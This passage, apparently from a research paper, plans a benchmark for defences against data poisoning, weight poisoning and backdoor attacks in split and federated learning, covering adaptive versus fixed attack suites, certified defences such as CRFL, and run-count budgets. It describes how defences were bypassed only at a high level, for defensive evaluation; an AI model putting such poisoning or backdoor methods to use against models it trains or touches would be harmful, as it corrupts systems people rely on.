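Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered at test time to fool a finished model, supports the objection. Vassilev and colleagues describe how defences repeatedly passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs. The attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defeated several defences that hid gradients from attackers. It replaced the hidden gradients with approximations, which none of those defences was designed to withstand. Tramèr and colleagues then broke 13 more defences, and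 argued that a new defence should be tested against an attack designed for it as well as the well-known ones.

A fixed list of attacks has also proved useful in the same field. In 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning for each defence. They ran it on more than 50 published models, and in all but one case they found lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. Many weak evaluations had gone unnoticed because nobody had run a decent standard test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, also accepts results from adaptive attacks that lower accuracy further.

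A fixed suite is therefore useful as a minimum. It can show that a defence has a known weakness, but a defence that passes still needs harder testing. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. They acknowledge that this is difficult and slow, which is why evaluations often skip it.

Designing a new attack against a defence is even slower for poisoning, because each attempt means training a new model. A common test would need to give a team that did not design the defence a set budget, such as 50 training runs for each defence. The result is of little use unless the new attack does at least as much damage as the best one on the fixed list.

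Adaptive results are also hard to compare, because one team may be more skilful or luckier than another. The benchmark should therefore rank defences by their worst result against the fixed suite, and report their worst result including adaptive attacks beside it as a warning. Successful adaptive attacks could be added to the next version of the suite, which would make it harder to fit a defence to the suite. Every published score would then need a version number.

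Defences with mathematical guarantees still need testing. CRFL, a federated defence, is proven to resist backdoors up to a certain strength. In *SoK*, data-poisoning attacks on MNIST succeeded 76.0% of the time against CRFL and 76.7% against plain averaging. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only attacks up to that strength.

### The number of runs

A reasonable fixed suite has eight conditions: no attack, untargeted and targeted label flipping, optimised weight poisoning, smash poisoning, smash poisoning combined with labels and with weights, and a backdoor. Ten methods would face them: plain averaging, the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, norm-bounding, DnC, FLTrust, HealSplit, TOFD and Wu and colleagues' filter for smashed data. With three cuts, three datasets, two ways of dividing the data and five seeds, the total is

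8 × 10 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 7,200 training runs.

Three attacks and three defences cannot be run at the federated end, because there are no smashed data there to poison or inspect. That leaves 5,850 runs. Repeating the two split cuts under SFLV2 would add as many as 4,800 more.

This design has at most 1,440 settings, compared with 2,040 in *SoK*, and uses five seeds for each, which makes up to 7,200 runs. If each run took one hour on one graphics processor, 7,200 runs would take 300 days, or 19 days on 16 processors. Slow attacks could greatly increase the total time. In *SoK*, the Fang attack, which repeatedly runs Krum to find an update that Krum will accept, took 97 times as long as normal training. If one of the eight conditions were that slow, its 900 runs alone would take about 87,000 hours. The ratio comes from a small network on MNIST, where normal training is very fast, so it would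 probably be lower for larger models.

A staged design would need far fewer runs.

| Stage | What runs | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 10 methods, 8 conditions, 2 settings, 2 seeds | 320 |
| Main comparison | Plain averaging and the 4 best defences, 8 conditions, 6 settings, 5 seeds | 1,200 |
| Adaptive attacks | The 4 best defences, 6 settings, 5 seeds | 120 |

The two screening settings should differ as much as possible, for example non-IID CIFAR-10 at an early cut and IID heartbeats at a middle cut. Screening should rank defences by their worst-case performance and keep at least one that needs no trusted data. The main comparison uses six of the 18 combinations of dataset, data division and cut, chosen so that each cut appears twice. The total is 1,640 runs, 23% of the full design, not counting runs for tuning defences and developing adaptive attacks.

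| | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Early cut | Middle cut |
| FEMNIST | Middle cut | Federated end |
| Heartbeats | Federated end | Early cut |

This arrangement can estimate the average effect of the cut only if that effect is similar across datasets. It does not include FEMNIST at an early cut, so it could not show whether early cuts protect image classifiers with ten classes but not one with 62. Defences that inspect smashed data would also run in only four of the six settings.

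Screening may also discard a defence that would have done well elsewhere. On evenly distributed MNIST data, Krum's worst case was 15.9% in the HealSplit paper and 77.9% in the TOFD paper, where only TOFD did better. A screening test with the HealSplit paper's settings would have eliminated Krum. Using two seeds adds to this risk. If runs have a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two defences' means has a standard error of two points, so a gap of less than about four points is no reason to drop one. Keeping another defence adds 240 runs to the main comparison, plus 30 with the adaptive attack.

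The tester can check how often screening goes wrong by running the five discarded defences in one more randomly chosen setting. With all eight conditions and two seeds, this takes 80 runs. If a discarded defence beats one that survived, the screening was too strict and the tester should add the discarded one to the main comparison.
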